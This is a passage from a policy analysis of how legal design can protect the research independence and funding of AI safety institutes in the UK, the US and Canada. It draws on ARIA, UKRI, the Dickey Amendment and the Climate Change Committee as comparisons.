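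That combination makes the funding harder to get. Trahan now wants to let states keep stricter rules. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject federal standards that cap what states can require, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). H.R. 9363 on its own avoids this dispute.

A bill to put CAISI into law could do fairly well in the next Congress. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat expected to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced one of her own in February, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* argues that AI measures will need support from both parties or a place in a larger bill that Congress has to pass, because most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and the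 president can veto them. The president should find it easier to sign a bill for a voluntary testing centre, which Kratsios has publicly supported, than one with binding safety rules. But Democrats may by then want binding rules and might not spend much effort on a centre without powers.

### British proposals for a legal right to test models

In November 2024, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that he planned to turn the institute into an arm's-length body and make its voluntary agreements with developers legally binding. He had not introduced a bill to do this when he renamed the institute three months later.

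In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an independent statutory AI oversight body with the power to impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further in its November report. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* says the committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and block a model's release.

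The regulator would be separate from the institute. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. This division helps research because developers may show testers an embarrassing weakness if those testers cannot fine them for it. However, the proposal would protect the institute's research only if the law also required the regulator to share its access with the institute. Otherwise the regulator might build its own testing team and compete with the institute for specialists.

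In October, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported a narrower government proposal to add a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, wherever in the world the companies are based.

A clause that lets a minister compel access to a model addresses a company's refusal, but it doesn't make the institute more independent of ministers. A minister could decline to use the power against a company the government was courting. A better law would let the institute request a model directly, require the company to explain any refusal in writing, and require the refusal to be reported to Parliament, which would make it public.

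A British right of access would also have limited force abroad. If an American developer had finished a model but did not yet sell it in Britain, a British court could order the company to provide it, but would have trouble enforcing the order against computers and staff in California. If the White House had asked the company to withhold the model, as it did during the 17-day interruption, the company would have to disobey one of the two governments, and it has more to lose in the United States. Britain's best means of pressure is to make testing a condition of sale or of government contracts, though a company might respond by delaying the British release.

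Forcing companies to give an institute access to their models may also damage a relationship that has produced good research. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. A company under a legal order can hand over a model but withhold the engineers, internal monitors and unfiltered versions that make a test informative.

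### What ARIA's founding Act protects

British ministers already fund research bodies that they cannot direct day to day. The clearest case is ARIA, one of the Alignment Project's backers. Parliament created it through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022, and ministers initially promised it £800 million.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 lets a minister dissolve the agency (ARIA) by regulations, but only after ten years. Closing it sooner would require Parliament to change the law. Ministers can direct ARIA's work on grounds of national security, but they have no general power to choose its research. The Act also lets ARIA give particular weight to projects with a high risk of failure, so one expensive failure does not prove that the agency has done its job badly.

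ARIA's funding is much less secure than its legal existence. Under the Act, a minister "may" make grants to ARIA, but the grants can be small, so the agency could exist in law for ten years and have almost nothing to spend in most of them. Ministers also appoint its chair.

The national security power would matter more for an AI institute than it does for ARIA, because almost everything the UK institute tests, from hacking to biological weapons, could count as a national security matter. If Parliament copied this power from ARIA's Act unchanged, a minister could use it to direct most of the institute's work. A safer version would allow directions about secrecy and the handling of dangerous material, but not about which questions to study or what to conclude. It could also require ministers to tell a parliamentary committee about each direction, in private if necessary.

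A safety institute should not copy ARIA's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. Parliament granted it to spare a small agency the paperwork, but the exemption makes it harder for outsiders to check who influenced a decision. ARIA's founding Act also does not ensure its independence from companies. Matt Clifford's role at Anthropic while he chaired ARIA shows why separate rules on conflicts of interest are necessary.

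### What UK Research and Innovation's statute protects

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the main public funder of British research, with a budget of around £9 billion a year. Its statute, the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, contains the Haldane principle, which it defines as the principle that decisions on individual proposals are "best taken following an evaluation of the quality and likely impact of the proposals". The Act gives peer review, in which other specialists judge a proposal, as an example.

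Ministers must "have regard to" this principle when they give UKRI money or directions. In British law, that means they must consider it properly but can decide that something else matters more. The principle also covers only individual proposals, so a minister can put £100 million into research on AI and hacking and nothing into research on AI and discrimination, as long as the minister doesn't choose the projects. The 2025 decision to drop bias from the institute's work could still have gone ahead under such a rule.

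The rule would still have some value for the institute's grants. A minister who wanted to cancel an award to a critic, or give one to a friend, would have to explain disregarding the judgement of specialists. The Alignment Project's selection process already resembles this, but the institute could change its own rules at any time.

Ministers can also pressure an arm's-length body without using any legal power. In October 2023 Michelle Donelan publicly asked UKRI to close an advisory group on equality after some members posted on social media about the war in Gaza. UKRI suspended the group, investigated, found no breach of its rules and later reinstated it. The Haldane principle was of little help because it protects decisions about individual research proposals, and none was at issue.

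### Canada's division of the work

Canada has tried to get some of this protection without a new law. In November 2024 it set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute inside the industry department, with C$50 million over five years. That is about C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's annual budget.

The institute's research has two parts. The National Research Council, a federal agency, carries out projects that the government asks for. CIFAR, an independent research charity, runs a programme in which researchers propose their own questions. Two academics, Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot, direct it. A minister who wants an urgent answer about fraud or foreign interference can get one from the Council without taking money from researchers studying other subjects.

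This design suits subjects that a government might find inconvenient. If Britain had placed its research on society with a body like CIFAR in 2023, Kyle could still have told the institute's staff to stop work on bias, but a team with a two-year grant could have finished its study. The protection comes from a funding agreement that the government can decline to renew. No Canadian statute guarantees CIFAR's part of the programme, and a charity that hopes for a renewal has some reason to avoid annoying the department that funds it.

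The Canadian division works best for research on people, institutions and open-weight models, and for mathematical work on alignment, because outside researchers rarely see secret information or unreleased models. It would be a poor way to organise a test like Zero Energy.

### How a single sentence reduced research on guns

Laws can also discourage research without forbidding it. In the best-known American case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, paid for research on gun injuries in the early 1990s. This included a 1993 study by Arthur Kellermann and colleagues that linked keeping a gun at home to a higher risk of homicide there. The National Rifle Association, which lobbies for gun owners, then campaigned to abolish the CDC's injury centre.

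Congress kept the centre but added a sentence to a 1996 spending law providing that none of the centre's money "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". People call it the Dickey Amendment, after its sponsor, Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas. Congress also moved $2.6 million of the centre's budget, the amount the centre had spent on firearm research the year before, to research on brain injuries.

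The amendment did not ban research, but CDC officials largely stopped funding studies of guns. Nobody had defined "promote", and a study that found guns dangerous might look like an argument for controlling them. Congress had also just taken away the exact sum the CDC had spent on the subject.

| Period | Money for gun research | Research published |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the amendment | $2.6 million a year from the CDC | The starting point for the comparison below |
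| By about 2012 | About $100,000 a year from the CDC | Down by about 60% between 1996 and 2010 |
| Fiscal year 2020 | $25 million, half for the CDC and half for the National Institutes of Health | Too early to show an effect |

The 2012 spending figure and the 60% fall are estimates by Mayors Against Illegal Guns, a group that campaigned for gun control and wanted the research restored. Stark and Shah's *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death* (2017) supports the general picture with a different method. It predicts the funding and number of papers for each major cause of death from the number of people it killed. Between 2004 and 2015, gun violence received $22 million in federal funding, or 1.6% of the predicted $1.4 billion. Researchers published 1,738 papers on it, or 4.5% of the predicted 38,897. Deaths are only one guide to how much research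 a subject deserves, but a gap this large is hard to explain in other ways.

In March 2018 Congress stated, in a report accompanying a spending law, that the CDC had the authority to research the causes of gun violence, but Congress added no money for this research. In late 2019 it approved the $25 million for fiscal year 2020, leaving the amendment in force.

The wording therefore stayed almost the same while the CDC's spending fell by 96% and later recovered. Funding changed, and so did officials' expectations of what Congress would do if they spent it. Dickey came to regret the result. In 2012 he and Mark Rosenberg, who had led the injury centre when Congress cut its budget, wrote an article calling for more research.

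The rules for AI research contain two similar phrases. CAISI's mandate includes opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, and H.R. 9363 would bar governments from regulating a company with information that the company gave CAISI. Neither forbids critical reports, but a cautious manager might hesitate to produce a finding that a regulator could cite, particularly if the next budget was due. Drafters could reduce this risk by adding a sentence stating that research and publication do not count as regulation, whatever others do with the results.

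### A new minister, a smaller budget and a refusal

| Design | New minister or president | Budget cut | Company refuses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute today | Can change the remit at once | No protection | No legal remedy |
| H.R. 9363 | Could not lawfully close the centre for five years, but could replace its director | Congress could provide less than $20 million | No legal remedy |
| British inspection clause | Would decide whether to use the power | No protection | An order or inspection, hard to enforce abroad |
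| ARIA's Act | Cannot close it for ten years without a new law | Ministers can cut grants | No legal remedy |
| UKRI's statute | Can change priorities but must consider expert judgement of proposals | Ministers can cut grants | No legal remedy |
| Canadian division | Can decline to renew CIFAR's funding | Existing grants offer some protection | No legal remedy |

A statute protects a research agenda most against a sudden decision by one person. If either institute had a founding Act, a minister who wanted a different body would need time and a parliamentary majority, and would have to make the case in public. A statute helps less when the government controls the legislature, as British governments usually do. No British Parliament can bind the next one, so a later majority could repeal even ARIA's ten-year protection.

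The common weakness of these protections is that they do not guarantee funding. In March 2021 the British government cut its aid budget, leaving UKRI with £125 million for aid-funded research that year, about £120 million less than it had already committed. Universities had to reduce or end projects that specialists had approved. The Haldane principle had protected the selection of those projects but not their funding. An endowment or a multi-year grant paid in advance would have been more useful. The UK institute received £240 million in 2025, which may protect it better than a founding Act with an annual budget would.

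Almost none of the existing bodies offers any protection against a company, because their designers were worried about politicians. ARIA and UKRI rarely need a company's permission to study something. An institute that combined a statute like ARIA's with a British right of access would be stronger than any design in the table, but it would still depend on ministers for money and on the US government for cooperation.

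### What an institute gives up for independence

A new public body needs a board, accounts, premises and pay rules before it can do much research. ARIA formally started in January 2023, almost a year after its Act was passed. A delay that long would be harmful in a field where the best models improve so quickly. Independence can later make hiring easier, because Parliament may free the body from civil service pay scales. An existing institute would do better to keep working inside its department until the new body was ready.

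Peer review also slows research. A research council commonly takes months to decide on an application, while the Challenge Fund takes weeks. A wait of months is acceptable for a two-year mathematics project, but much less so for a study of a model that will be obsolete by the time the reviewers reply.

Research that uses secret information is harder to keep independent of ministers. The agencies that hold the information decide whom to trust with it, and they may share less with a body whose director can publish without permission. Security vetting and secure offices solve part of the problem. H.R. 9363 avoids most of it by keeping the centre inside the Commerce Department, where it could run classified tests and would have to consult the intelligence agencies. CIFAR's researchers, by contrast, work outside government.

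Influence may be the hardest thing for an institute to replace if it is separated from government. Andy Burnham quoted the UK institute's November letter in public within a day, whereas a separate body might have waited weeks for a meeting. But a separate body can still be heard. The Climate Change Committee, which advises the British government on emissions, must report on progress to Parliament every year under the Climate Change Act 2008, and ministers must respond. The committee cannot make them follow its advice, but they cannot stop the report. None of the American or British proposals for AI would give an institute's researchers an equivalent duty to publish.
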